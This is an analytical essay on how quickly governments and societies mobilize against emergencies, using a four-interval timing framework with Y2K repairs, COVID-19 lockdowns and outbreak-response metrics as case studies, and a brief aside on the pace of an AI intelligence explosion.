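# How fast societies mobilize defenses in an emergency, from Y2K to Operation Warp Speed

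## How to time an emergency mobilization

A defensive mobilization is an organized effort to protect against a threat faster than ordinary procedures would allow. The term comes from armies, but civilian governments, firms and households mobilize too. In the late 1990s, programmers in many countries repaired computer systems that stored the year as two digits so they would still work when the date changed to 2000 (the "Y2K" problem). In 2020, the United States government paid drug companies through Operation Warp Speed to test and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines at the same time.

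Some mobilizations use what already exists, while others have to create something new. For armed forces, *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) distinguishes operational mobilization, which activates and deploys existing units, from strategic mobilization, which expands spending, personnel and weapons production. Closing schools is closer to operational mobilization, and inventing a vaccine is closer to strategic mobilization. Comparing the speed of such different efforts requires timing them all the same way.

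### The four intervals

Economists faced a similar problem when they asked how quickly a government can counter a recession. In his 1948 article *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman divided the delay into three lags: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. The same division works for emergencies if the last lag is split in two, because months can pass between the first dose of a vaccine and the protection of a whole population.

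The recognition interval runs from when someone could have known of a threat to when the people able to act accept that it is real. The decision interval runs from that acceptance to the commitment of money and authority, such as a vote of funds or a legally binding order. The deployment interval runs from that commitment to the first working protection. The coverage interval runs from the first working protection until most of the people at risk are protected.

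The start of the recognition interval is harder to date than the other points, because it requires judging what people could have known at the time. A warning that looks clear in hindsight may have come alongside dozens of false ones.

A measure can be quick to start but slow to take effect, or the reverse. Friedman observed that a central bank can buy bonds almost as soon as it decides to, but he expected the purchases to take a long time to change what people spend. Government spending on goods and services takes longest to start but then puts people to work almost at once. He called much of this analysis conjectural, but he was more confident that advance planning removes only part of the delay. Even if a legislature settles its tax changes beforehand, taxpayers and officials still have to learn about them, and someone has to print the forms.

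Public health officials already time their work in separate intervals. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of Liberia, explains that under the 7-1-7 target, which dates from 2021, a country should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete a set of early response actions within 7 days of notification. Detection and notification together roughly match the recognition interval. The 7 days for early response cover the decision interval and the start of deployment, and the target has no equivalent of coverage. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the target draws on data from 296 outbreaks in 2017–2019, in which the median was 8 days to detection and 3 days to notification. In a separate review of 41 events, 54% met the detection target, 71% the notification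 target and 49% the response target.

### Three months or four years

A hypothetical town of 1,000 houses shows how much the measured length of a mobilization depends on when the clock starts and stops. On 1 March 2020 a surveyor tells the town council that the riverbank has sunk and that a flood of a size seen about once in thirty years would now cross it. The council files the report without acting on it. On 1 November 2022 the river floods the lowest streets, and the council accepts that the town needs a wall. After ten months of argument over the route and the tax, the council votes on 1 September 2023 to fund the wall and gives its engineer the power to close roads and dig up gardens. By 1 December the builders have finished the first stretch, which has both ends on high ground and protects 150 houses. They finish the rest on 1 March 2024, and the wall then protects 900 houses.

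| Interval | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Surveyor's report, 1 March 2020 | Council accepts the danger, 1 November 2022 | 32 months |
| Decision | 1 November 2022 | Council votes money and powers, 1 September 2023 | 10 months |
| Deployment | 1 September 2023 | First stretch protects 150 houses, 1 December 2023 | 3 months |
| Coverage | 1 December 2023 | Wall protects 900 of 1,000 houses, 1 March 2024 | 3 months |
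| Total | 1 March 2020 | 1 March 2024 | 48 months |

The mayor, the builder and a resident can all give truthful but different answers about how long the town took to put up a flood defense. The mayor can say three months, and the builder, who counts from the vote to the last stretch, can say six. A resident who has read the surveyor's report can say four years. The builder's answer is the most useful for estimating how fast builders work once they have money. The four years matter more to a family deciding whether to buy a house by the river, because the river could have flooded badly at any time in them.

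The table also shows that the wall would have been finished three months sooner if the builders had worked twice as fast, and twenty months sooner if the council had taken one year to accept the report.

Real cases have the same ambiguity. Lamorde (2023), in slides on Uganda's outbreak of Sudan virus disease, a form of Ebola, dates its emergence to 5 August 2022, its detection and notification to 17 September and the early response to 26 September. The response took 9 days from detection, or 52 days from emergence. (The slides give 46 days for detection, but their dates are 43 days apart.) Global Health Now (2026) reports that when Ebola returned in 2025, Uganda detected the outbreak in 10 days and began to respond in one, and credits officials' work on the delays in earlier outbreaks. Most of the time saved was in detection.

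The best-known timeline for vaccines is the 100 Days Mission of CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* counts from the recognition of a threat to a vaccine that is ready for initial authorization and manufacturing at scale. GloPID-R, a network of research funders, starts the same count when scientists sequence a pathogen "and/or" when someone recognizes the need for a vaccine. Those moments can be weeks apart, which is a large difference in a count of 100 days. Either way, the count stops near the end of the deployment interval, so a country could meet the target with nearly everyone still unvaccinated on day 100.

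### Head start

The four intervals leave out any head start, meaning the knowledge, equipment, factories or trained people that existed before the emergency and that the response used. If the town's engineer already had drawings for a wall from an earlier scheme and a yard full of steel sheeting from a canceled harbor job, the three months from the vote to the first stretch of wall depended on both. A neighboring town with neither might need a year for the same work.

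The first COVID-19 vaccine won emergency approval 326 days after scientists identified the virus, compared with a previous record of four years. GloPID-R attributes the speed partly to earlier research on other coronaviruses. Scientists would not have that advantage against a virus from an unstudied family, so the 326 days are weak evidence of how long a vaccine for such a virus would take.

American industry was unprepared when the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. By Harrison's account, American factories made only 10% of the artillery and tanks that American forces used in the First World War, and 20% of the aircraft. In the Second World War, American factories increased production to supply the Allies well before the United States entered the war. Harrison calls this a "head start" but adds that the mobilization was still far from smooth.

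Governments can also create a head start on purpose. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026) recommends a library of prototype vaccines for the most worrying viral families, along with financing, emergency authorization rules and logistics that governments agree on before an outbreak. The library would shorten the deployment interval, and the agreements would shorten the decision interval. The paper treats the decision interval as the more neglected problem because many of the necessary capabilities already exist and the main barriers are often "operational rather than technical". Richard Hatchett of CEPI similarly told the global development news outlet Devex that much of the work behind a 100-day vaccine has to be done before the pathogen appears.

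Response times are hard to compare without a list of what the responders had at the start. A response that took one year after ten years of preparation is not obviously faster than one that took three years from nothing.

### Steps in sequence and steps at once

Suppose a mobilization has three steps: making a product (6 months), preparing warehouses (4 months) and training staff (3 months). If each step has to wait for the one before, the mobilization takes 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 months. If all three can run at once, it takes as long as the longest step, 6 months, which is less than half the time even though no step is done faster.

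Overlapping the steps also changes which spending saves time. When the steps run in sequence, a month saved on any of them is a month off the total, so spending enough to cut the warehouse work from 4 months to 1 shortens the total from 13 months to 10. When the steps run at once, the same spending saves no time, because the product still takes 6 months. Spending more on training wouldn't help either. The product is the bottleneck, the step that sets the total time. Cutting it from 6 months to 5 brings the total to 5, but cutting it to 2 brings the total only to 4, because the warehouses then become the bottleneck.

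Most real projects lie between these extremes. If the staff can train only in finished warehouses, those two steps form a chain of 4 + 3 = 7 months. Manufacturing takes only 6 months, so the project takes 7, and a faster factory would not shorten it. Engineers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and its length is the minimum time for the whole project, according to a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University. Spending extra to finish a step sooner is called "crashing" in the Project Management Institute's *Linear programming*, which warns that crashing a step off the critical path is "of no avail". The critical path can change as steps slip or finish early. In *Critical Path Management*, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, therefore advises managers to recalculate it after every status update and to watch the steps that are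 within a few days of becoming critical.

Mobilizations for war have repeatedly run into a bottleneck that planners could have foreseen. Harrison lists four foundations of mobilization (economic strength, workforce, industrial capacity and political will) and argues that any one of them can hold back the rest. In 1917 Congress created a national draft within weeks of declaring war, and the number of soldiers grew about tenfold within months. Equipment lagged so far behind that a faster draft would only have added soldiers without guns. American troops did not enter major combat in large numbers until the summer of 1918.

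Overlapping the steps of a mobilization can waste money. Staff may train for a product that later fails its tests, and warehouses may turn out to be the wrong kind. At-risk investment is spending on a later step before an earlier one has shown that the product works.

### Acting on the threat people believe in

People respond to the danger they perceive, which may be larger or smaller than the real one. The invented council had the surveyor's report for 32 months and acted only when it saw water in the streets, though the danger was the same the day before the flood as the day after. If the surveyor had been wrong about the riverbank and the council had believed him at once, the town would have built its wall years sooner to protect against an unlikely flood.

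At the start of the American Civil War, the War Department vastly underestimated the size of the conflict, Harrison writes. In June 1861, nearly two months after the first battle, the head of the Army's Ordnance Bureau reported that the government had not yet bought any muskets. Its armory at Springfield was making 2,500 arms a month. Public perception matters too. Harrison cites research that people accept steep sacrifices against a threat they see as existential but may resist even modest ones if confronting the threat seems optional. Leaders who want a fast response therefore have to describe the danger. People may never believe them if they publish too little evidence, and if what they publish proves wrong, leaders lose the trust they will need in the next emergency.

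Outbreak responses often stall before officials know there is an emergency. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand between January 2024 and June 2025. Bottlenecks delayed detection in 530 of them, response in 259 and notification in 227. The most common single cause was patients being slow to seek care. Some perhaps lived far from a clinic, and others presumably did not think they were seriously ill. These bottlenecks were self-reported in one country's health system, and it is hard to tell from them how long each delay lasted.

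A fast mobilization is therefore evidence that people believed strongly in the threat and were well organized, but only indirect evidence that the threat was grave. Societies have responded quickly to dangers that turned out to be small and slowly to dangers that killed many people.

### AI takeoff and the intelligence explosion

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and estimates of its length run from months or less to decades. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI systems improve AI, so that years of progress happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines (quoted in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The length of a takeoff also depends on when timing starts,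 and a report from the funder Open Philanthropy starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Safeguards can take years to establish, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and an intelligence explosion would outrun normal policymaking, so people ask whether past emergency speeds would be enough. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that human thought and the schedules of institutions would not speed up along with the technology.

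## Changing behavior within days: spring 2020

Staying at home requires no manufacturing or new technology. In spring 2020 it was most people's main protection against COVID-19, because the first vaccine approvals were about nine months away. Governments in Europe and the United States issued legal orders six to eight weeks after the first international warning, and many people had already changed their habits by then.

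### From warning to order

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, so every government had the same public warning that day. Italy declared its own state of emergency a day later. On 21 February, Italian health officials reported an outbreak in the northern region of Lombardy. The government sealed off eleven towns within days and extended stay-at-home rules to the whole country on 10 March.

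The United Kingdom first tried to slow the virus with voluntary measures. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates, according to the *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public investigation of the country's pandemic response. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if infected and to keep their distance from others, and on 23 March it made staying at home compulsory.

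In the United States, it was mostly states and counties that decided whether to issue stay-at-home orders. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and California issued the first statewide order on 19 March, according to *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*. Illinois followed on 20 March and most other states within two or three weeks, though Arkansas never issued an order and Utah's was voluntary.

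| Place | Later alarm | Stay-at-home order | Days from 30 January | Days from later alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Outbreak in Lombardy, 21 February | 10 March | 40 | 18 |
| California | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, 11 March | 19 March | 49 | 8 |
| Illinois | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, 11 March | 20 March | 50 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | Cases far above earlier estimates, 13 March | 23 March | 53 | 10 |

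The last column cannot be used to rank the governments, because the counts start from different alarms. Italy's starts with a first cluster, and California's starts when Lombardy's hospitals were already overloaded. But in all four places, more than half of the time had passed before the later alarm. The British order also came 13 days after the Italian one, so British ministers, unlike Italian ones, had a nearby example to watch.

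Britain took far longer to recognize the emergency than to put its stay-at-home order into effect. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced the order on the evening of 23 March, and people could obey it at once. Graham Medley, an epidemic modeler who advised the government, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it was clear as early as February that the health service would be overwhelmed (BBC News, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*). Even counting from the last day of February, the order came 23 days later. The Inquiry blames limited testing, weak surveillance, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. That belief seems to have made officials slower to worry, which complicates the case for preparation.

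### Paid work moves home

In 1980, about 0.75% of American workers worked from home three or more days a week. By 2018, the share was 4%. In May 2020, more than 60% of full paid workdays took place at home.

Part of that jump occurred because many people whose jobs could not be done from home had lost them or stopped working, which raised the home share among those still working. That May, about 40% of Americans aged 20 to 64 were working from home, 26% were working on business premises, and roughly a third were not working. The home share among those still working was therefore 40 out of 66, or 61%. The survey series also starts in May, so it cannot show which week people moved to working from home.

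The shift to working from home was large, and much of it lasted. In *The Evolution of Work from Home*, Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023) estimate that people worked 28% of paid workdays from home in June 2023. That is four times their estimate for 2019, which implies a 2019 share of about 7%.

### Fear and the law

Visits to shops collapsed at nearly the same time as stay-at-home orders were issued, which makes the effect of the orders hard to isolate. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the University of Chicago economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to do so using location records from almost 45 million mobile phones, about a tenth of American devices. They counted customers at 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries and found that visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the week of 12 April. Much of the fall came before most jurisdictions had ordered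 anybody to stay home.

Their first, deliberately naive calculation compared each business's visits in weeks with and without a local order, and the order appeared to cut visits by about half. But a rising death count can frighten customers and push a governor to act in the same week, and this comparison would then attribute the whole drop in visits to the order.

The better comparison uses commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work. Some of these zones cross a state line. Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, next door in Iowa, were not. People on both sides had similar local news and presumably similar fears. In simplified form, the equation is:

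ln(visits) = β × order + γ × deaths + business effect + zone-and-week effect

"Order" is 1 if the county has a stay-at-home order that week and 0 otherwise, and "deaths" is a transformed count of COVID-19 deaths in the county. The business effect removes permanent differences between shops. The zone-and-week effect removes whatever affected the whole area that week, including its general level of fear. β then compares visits to neighboring shops under different rules. The estimate is −0.076, or about 7% fewer visits under an order. By this estimate, the orders account for about 7 points of the 60-point fall, and people's own choices account for most of the rest.

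Several other results fit this reading. At the low point, the busiest fifth of businesses had lost over 70% of their traffic and the quietest fifth only about 45%, as one would expect if customers were avoiding crowds. Imposing orders cut visits by 8%, and repealing them raised visits by only 5%. Goolsbee and Syverson found no sign that people had rushed to the shops the week before an order or driven across the border to escape one.

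It is easy to read too much into the 7 points, though. The phone data cover shops, restaurants, personal services and recreation, but not offices or factories. If an order frightened people across the border into staying home, the design also counts their response as voluntary. A family in Davenport, for example, may well have taken the Illinois order as a sign that the outbreak was serious. And the 7 points measure only the effect of general stay-at-home orders. Separate restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30%, while visits to food shops rose by 27%.

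Other studies divide the economic decline differently between voluntary changes in behavior and legal restrictions. Goolsbee and Syverson cite work by Aum, Lee and Shin on South Korea, where employment collapsed in regions with larger outbreaks even though the country had no large lockdowns. But they also cite Gupta and colleagues, who attributed 60% of the fall in American employment to state distancing policies, although they could not rule out that the fall began earlier. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, compared economic growth in 42 countries. Some of their estimates pointed to the death rate as an important cause of the slump, while others pointed more to the strictness of the lockdown. The estimated size of the legal effect depends on the method, but there is stronger evidence that voluntary change began early in America.

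Relying on voluntary change delays the response. Customers in Goolsbee and Syverson's data stayed away more as local deaths rose, but people who wait for deaths in their own county are reacting to infections from roughly three weeks earlier. Officials can warn people sooner if they have enough tests to detect infections.

### Why it took days

Millions of office workers already had laptops and broadband at home when they were ordered to stay there in spring 2020. Barrero and colleagues stress that earlier developments, including web-based tools, had made the shift to remote work possible. Under the same order in 1990, these workers would have had little more than a telephone to work with.

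Households could also act separately. A family could stop eating out without waiting for a supplier, a permit or its neighbors, so no single delay could hold everyone up. Firms needed somewhat more coordination, but each could send its own staff home. Governments made staying home more affordable with relief money, and paid it out so quickly that they lost a good deal of it to fraud.

Governments could also act faster because closures were partly reversible. A government that closes restaurants by mistake can reopen them, so it needs less proof before acting than one about to spend billions on a factory. But children could not get back a missed term, and many businesses had closed for good by the time customers could return. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), none of the four governments of the United Kingdom had a strategy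 for leaving the first lockdown when they entered it, and none had adequately considered how closing schools would affect children.

### Who could not stay home, and for how long others did

A quarter of working-age Americans were still working on business premises in May 2020, including nurses, warehouse staff and others whose jobs can't be done remotely. College graduates were far more likely to work from home. In Britain, older people, disabled people and some ethnic minority groups faced a higher risk of dying, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the restrictions also harmed vulnerable and disadvantaged people. The "Stay At Home" message was effective at maximizing compliance in the first lockdown, but its simplicity may also have discouraged people from leaving home for medical treatment they needed.

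Caution then eased. Americans' visits to businesses began to recover after mid-April, and the share of paid work done at home fell steadily from May to late October. But that share rose again in November as infections increased and some governments brought restrictions back, so people were at least partly responding to the danger and the rules, and had not simply grown tired. Early British scientific advice had assumed that people would soon stop complying, an idea known as "behavioural fatigue". The Inquiry treats that assumption as a mistake, according to *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2025), which is otherwise critical of the Inquiry's reasoning.

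Some of the loss of compliance was avoidable. Rules that differed by area and nation were hard to follow, and confusion between advice and law made some of them practically impossible for police to enforce. BBC News reported the Inquiry's view that alleged rule-breaking by people who had helped write the rules, such as the trip to Durham by the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings, made others more likely to ignore them.

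### What a week cost

On 20 November 2025 the Inquiry published its findings on the four governments' decisions and summed up their response as "too little, too late". It concluded that the mandatory lockdown should have come a week earlier, which modeling showed would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It also said the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory measures of 16 March had come sooner. The Inquiry nonetheless defended the lockdown order of 23 March, because by then all four governments had clear advice that the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life.

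The 23,000 figure came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which simulated a lockdown on 16 March and estimated that it would have reduced deaths by 48% compared with the actual one. If infections double every three and a half days, acting seven days earlier means acting when there are a quarter as many infections, and later deaths would fall by about 75%. A 48% reduction corresponds to a doubling time of a little over seven days. On this rough reckoning, Ferguson's estimate implies that the epidemic was growing more slowly in the week before the lockdown than it would have unchecked.

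In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the claim in the Inquiry's executive summary that modeling "has established" the reduction. The Inquiry conceded that "established" was too definitive. Connah noted in its reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that the regulator was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions on the timing of lockdowns.

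Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, according to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They argue that the model depends on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading and how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and that it mixes the effect of an earlier law with the effect of earlier voluntary caution. The second objection is reasonable, given how much Americans changed their behavior without orders. It weakens the claim that an earlier legal order alone would have saved 23,000 people, but it does much less to weaken the claim that some kind of action a week earlier would have saved many.

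*The politics of timing and the fear of speaking out*, published in the newsletter Trust the Evidence, argues that infections in Britain were already falling before the lockdown order of 23 March. Deaths peaked on 8 April, and allowing three weeks from infection to death puts the peak in infections around 18 March. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers expected. But the estimated date depends on the assumed delay, and 16 days instead of 21 would put the peak in infections on 23 March. An earlier peak would also be consistent with people responding to the advice of 16 March, in which case earlier advice would presumably have helped too.

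An American estimate of the effect is smaller. According to *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery*, Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues found that locking down one day earlier would have cut the national death rate by 2.4%. Compounded over seven days, that is about 16%, a third of Ferguson's figure. The countries and methods differ, so both estimates could be right, but the gap is a reason to treat 23,000 as one estimate within a wide range.

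By autumn 2020 the UK had tests, remote-work habits and experience of a lockdown, but some of its governments still acted slowly. Scientists advised the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" began 18 days later. The Inquiry found that a short lockdown in England in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the national one that began on 5 November. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly, its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown.

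## Repairing systems by a fixed date: Y2K

Programmers repairing computers for the year 2000 knew the exact second their systems might fail, and nobody could postpone it, whereas British ministers in March 2020 could not know how much harm another week's delay would do. The repair needed no new invention, but people had to find a simple fault in thousands of systems, correct it and check the corrections in time. The United States government started late but reported in December 1999 that 99.9% of its most important systems were ready.

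### The two-digit year

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved some by storing 1965 as 65. They expected companies and governments to replace the systems before the shortcut caused trouble, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Many of the programs were still running in the 1990s, especially in finance.

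To find the age of someone born in 1960, a program that stores years as two digits subtracts 60 from 99 in 1999 and gets 39. In 2000 it subtracts 60 from 00 and gets −60. Depending on how the programmer wrote the next step, the system might stop, reject the record, or pass a wrong answer to other systems. A program that read 00 as 1900 could also reject 29 February 2000, a valid date, because 1900 was not a leap year.

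People also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and medical devices. Owners usually could not reprogram a faulty chip and would have to scrap the device that contained it.

### Early warnings

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who thought the danger exaggerated, recounts in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that people interested in computers had been discussing the fault since the 1980s, but it did not attract political attention until the late 1990s. Commenting on Quiggin's later blog post, *Y2K*, a programmer who entered the business in the late 1980s recalls that developers knew about the fault but left it alone even during major overhauls, when correcting it would have made sense.

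A federal working group formed in late 1995, and a House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing in April 1996. In February 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) put Y2K on its list of high-risk federal operations. From May 1997 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to report their progress every quarter. President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion on 4 February 1998 to coordinate the work, and Congress voted $3.35 billion in emergency money that October.

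Counted from the 1980s, the recognition interval lasted roughly a decade. The Council was created 22 months after the first hearing, and the emergency money came 30 months after it, though agencies were already spending from their ordinary budgets. Their early reports showed little urgency. According to Ferris's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997), 21% of the important systems were ready in the first round of reports, and no agency said that it was behind schedule.

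### The repair, step by step

Agencies first had to inventory their systems. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, said no federal agency had a complete inventory before Y2K, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

Agencies then ranked the systems by importance and labeled the ones they could not do their jobs without "mission-critical." The Defense Department traced how information moved through each of its main missions and so identified the systems each mission depended on. In March 1999, OMB picked out 42 "high-impact" programs, such as food stamps and Medicare, that had to keep running from end to end.

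In the next phase, renovation, programmers could expand every year to four digits, or keep two digits and add a rule, for example that 00 to 49 meant 2000 to 2049. Sometimes it was easier to replace a system or do without it. Of the mission-critical systems not yet ready in February 1999, agencies were repairing 71%, replacing 20% and retiring 9%, according to OMB (1999).

Testers then ran the renovated system with its clock set forward. If it passed, they checked that it could still exchange data with connected systems, which might belong to a state government or a contractor. Agencies call this end-to-end testing.

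The last step was a contingency plan for working without the system. An agency needed one even if its own repairs were perfect, because it still depended on other people's electricity, telephones and data.

### How fast the work went

The agencies' reports to OMB make it possible to calculate a speed for each stage of the work.

| Date of figures | Mission-critical systems reported ready | Months since previous figure | Percentage points gained per month |
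|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | – | – |
| May 1998 | 40% | 12 | 1.6 |
| November 1998 | 61% | 6 | 3.5 |
| End of March 1999 | 92% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | 8.5 | 0.9 |

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999), testimony from January, also gives the 61% figure, as 39% not yet ready. Agencies had reported it in November, so counting from January would roughly double the apparent speed of the next stage. The last stage was slow partly because few systems remained, and those were presumably the hardest to fix.

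Some of the reported progress came from shortening the list of mission-critical systems. OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998) shows the share of ready systems rising from 35% to 40% between February and May 1998, while the list shrank from 7,850 systems to 7,336. The number of ready systems grew by fewer than 200, which would have raised the share by only about two points if the list had stayed the same length. *OMB cracks down on Y2K slowpokes* (1998), in Government Executive, a magazine for federal managers, also attributes much of that quarter's progress to reclassification. By November the list was down to 6,696. Dropping minor systems was often sensible, but it did not make them ready.

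The figures also depended on agencies' own reports. The Department of Commerce (1999) had reported 80% of its critical systems ready in November 1998, but a review of that figure noted that the department had only recently begun verifying its bureaus' reports.

### What the deadline added

Work sped up in 1998 because OMB set earlier deadlines and made agencies report against them; the arrival of 2000 alone can't explain the change, since that date had always been known. OMB originally wanted repaired systems in service by November 1999, which would have left less than two months to deal with unexpected problems. In a report on the November 1997 figures, the White House moved that target up to March 1999 so that agencies could test systems in real use. Programmers had to finish renovation by September 1998, and testing was due by the end of January 1999.

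In 1990, a manager could believe every warning and still leave Y2K repairs to a successor. After 1997, the next quarterly report named any agency that fell behind, and the House subcommittee graded agencies publicly. In June 1998, OMB's deputy director for management gave lagging agencies one week to submit a month-by-month plan in a memo titled *Progress Addressing the Year 2000 Computer Problem in Mission Critical Systems* (DeSeve, 1998). That August, the Secretary of Defense told his department to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness, an instruction the department later called a turning point.

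In November 1998 the subcommittee's chairman, Stephen Horn, estimated that nearly a third of mission-critical systems would miss the March target at the current rate of repair, Government Executive (1998) reported. The rate then nearly doubled, and 8% missed it. Eleven of the 24 major agencies were late with at least one system, and their unfinished work included air traffic control and Medicare claims.

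Because the deadline could not move, agencies shortened their lists of systems to repair and kept raising their cost estimates, from $2.8 billion in 1997 to $5 billion in mid-1998. *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (Route Fifty, 1998) reported an estimate of $6.4 billion that November. The final federal bill was about $8.5 billion, about three times the first estimate.

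The deadline was only one cause of the acceleration. Emergency money arrived in October 1998, the same month Congress gave companies limited legal protection for sharing what they knew about Y2K, which many had feared would lead to lawsuits or antitrust trouble. The government let agencies rehire retired staff on full pay and offer bonuses to programmers who might leave. Systems on which work had started in 1997 would have been finishing testing by early 1999 anyway.

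Repair tools improved too. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of code on a large business computer, and forecasters expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998. Automated tools cut it to a few pennies, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank set up to help countries coordinate. At those prices, the cost of repairing a 300,000-line program fell from at least $300,000 to perhaps $10,000. Organizations could also share fixes openly, whereas suppliers often have to repair security flaws in secret.

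### Why testing took longest

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (June 1998) called testing "the most extensive and expensive part of remediation". A programmer might correct a date calculation in minutes, but showing that the correction had broken nothing else meant running the whole program, often many times. Large systems also exchange data with others, and by 1999 agencies and their partners had altered many of these connected systems. If a test failed, any of the altered systems could be at fault. In testimony also titled *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, the senior GAO official Willemssen (1999) noted that this made problems harder to isolate and correct. Partners also had to be ready to test at the same time.

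OMB's report for November 1998 shows that programmers had finished renovating 90% of the systems under repair, but testers had finished with only 60%. By February 1999 the shares were 96% and 87%, and 76% of the systems were back in service. Testing was therefore the bottleneck in late 1998, and rewriting code faster, even with today's AI tools, would mostly have lengthened the queue for testing.

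Skipping the tests would have been risky. The Department of Health and Human Services reported that 54 systems run by outside Medicare contractors were ready at the end of 1998, but after an independent contractor checked them, GAO concluded that none was ready. Among systems that other agencies had counted as ready, checks found a date error in one at the Environmental Protection Agency and faulty data exchanges in four at the Indian Health Service. The 92% figure for March 1999 probably included other systems wrongly counted as ready.

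### What failed on the day

Most of the failures after midnight were small, and staff corrected them quickly. The most serious federal failure was in a military intelligence system whose ground station could not process satellite data. The Defense Department used backup procedures until the station was fully working again on 3 January. A system that warns air traffic controllers of dangerous wind shifts stopped at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. Another system began sending out weather data for the year 2010.

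By mid-February, Medicare contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. They came from 872 submitters, most of them health care providers that had not upgraded their own systems. In Oregon, a fault delayed some welfare payments by a day. On 29 February, Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility did not recognize the date and was out of service for about ten hours, but other ways of checking were available.

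The number of failures elsewhere is uncertain. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) notes that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international center, even though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Companies had no reason to publicize faults they had already fixed.

### Was the repair necessary?

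The Senate committee estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K, including the federal money. When little went wrong, some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that most of them had been pointless, and the outcome is consistent with both explanations.

Quiggin argues that the experience of countries that prepared little suggests the Y2K threat was overstated. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British campaign group, Taskforce 2000, advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. But it was clear that computers in Europe were working before midnight reached New York. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems.

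Quiggin also looked at 1999, when many organizations began their 2000 financial year and their accounting systems had to handle the new dates. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would come that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so Gartner's ratio implied no such failures in 2000. He concluded that "fix on failure", or repairing systems only after they broke, would have been enough for most systems, except a few critical ones that had to run without interruption.

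The argument from 1999 is the weaker of the two, because large organizations had been repairing their systems for a year or more and a repaired system does not fail. In surveys before the rollover, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, though the public had heard about almost none of them. That figure, which Quiggin takes from the President's Council, shows that the fault was widespread and supports his view that companies could usually fix it after it appeared.

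Defenders of the repair answered the Italian example in several ways. The Senate committee suggested that observers had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. It added that some countries had turned computer clocks back, and that many infrastructure operators had extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation. Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to admit their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

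The International Y2K Cooperation Center argued that spending differed less between countries than it appeared. The center adjusted each country's spending for the number of automated systems there, but its index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Its better argument is that late starters paid less for the same work, because by 1999 they could buy cheap tools and others had already found out which devices were safe.

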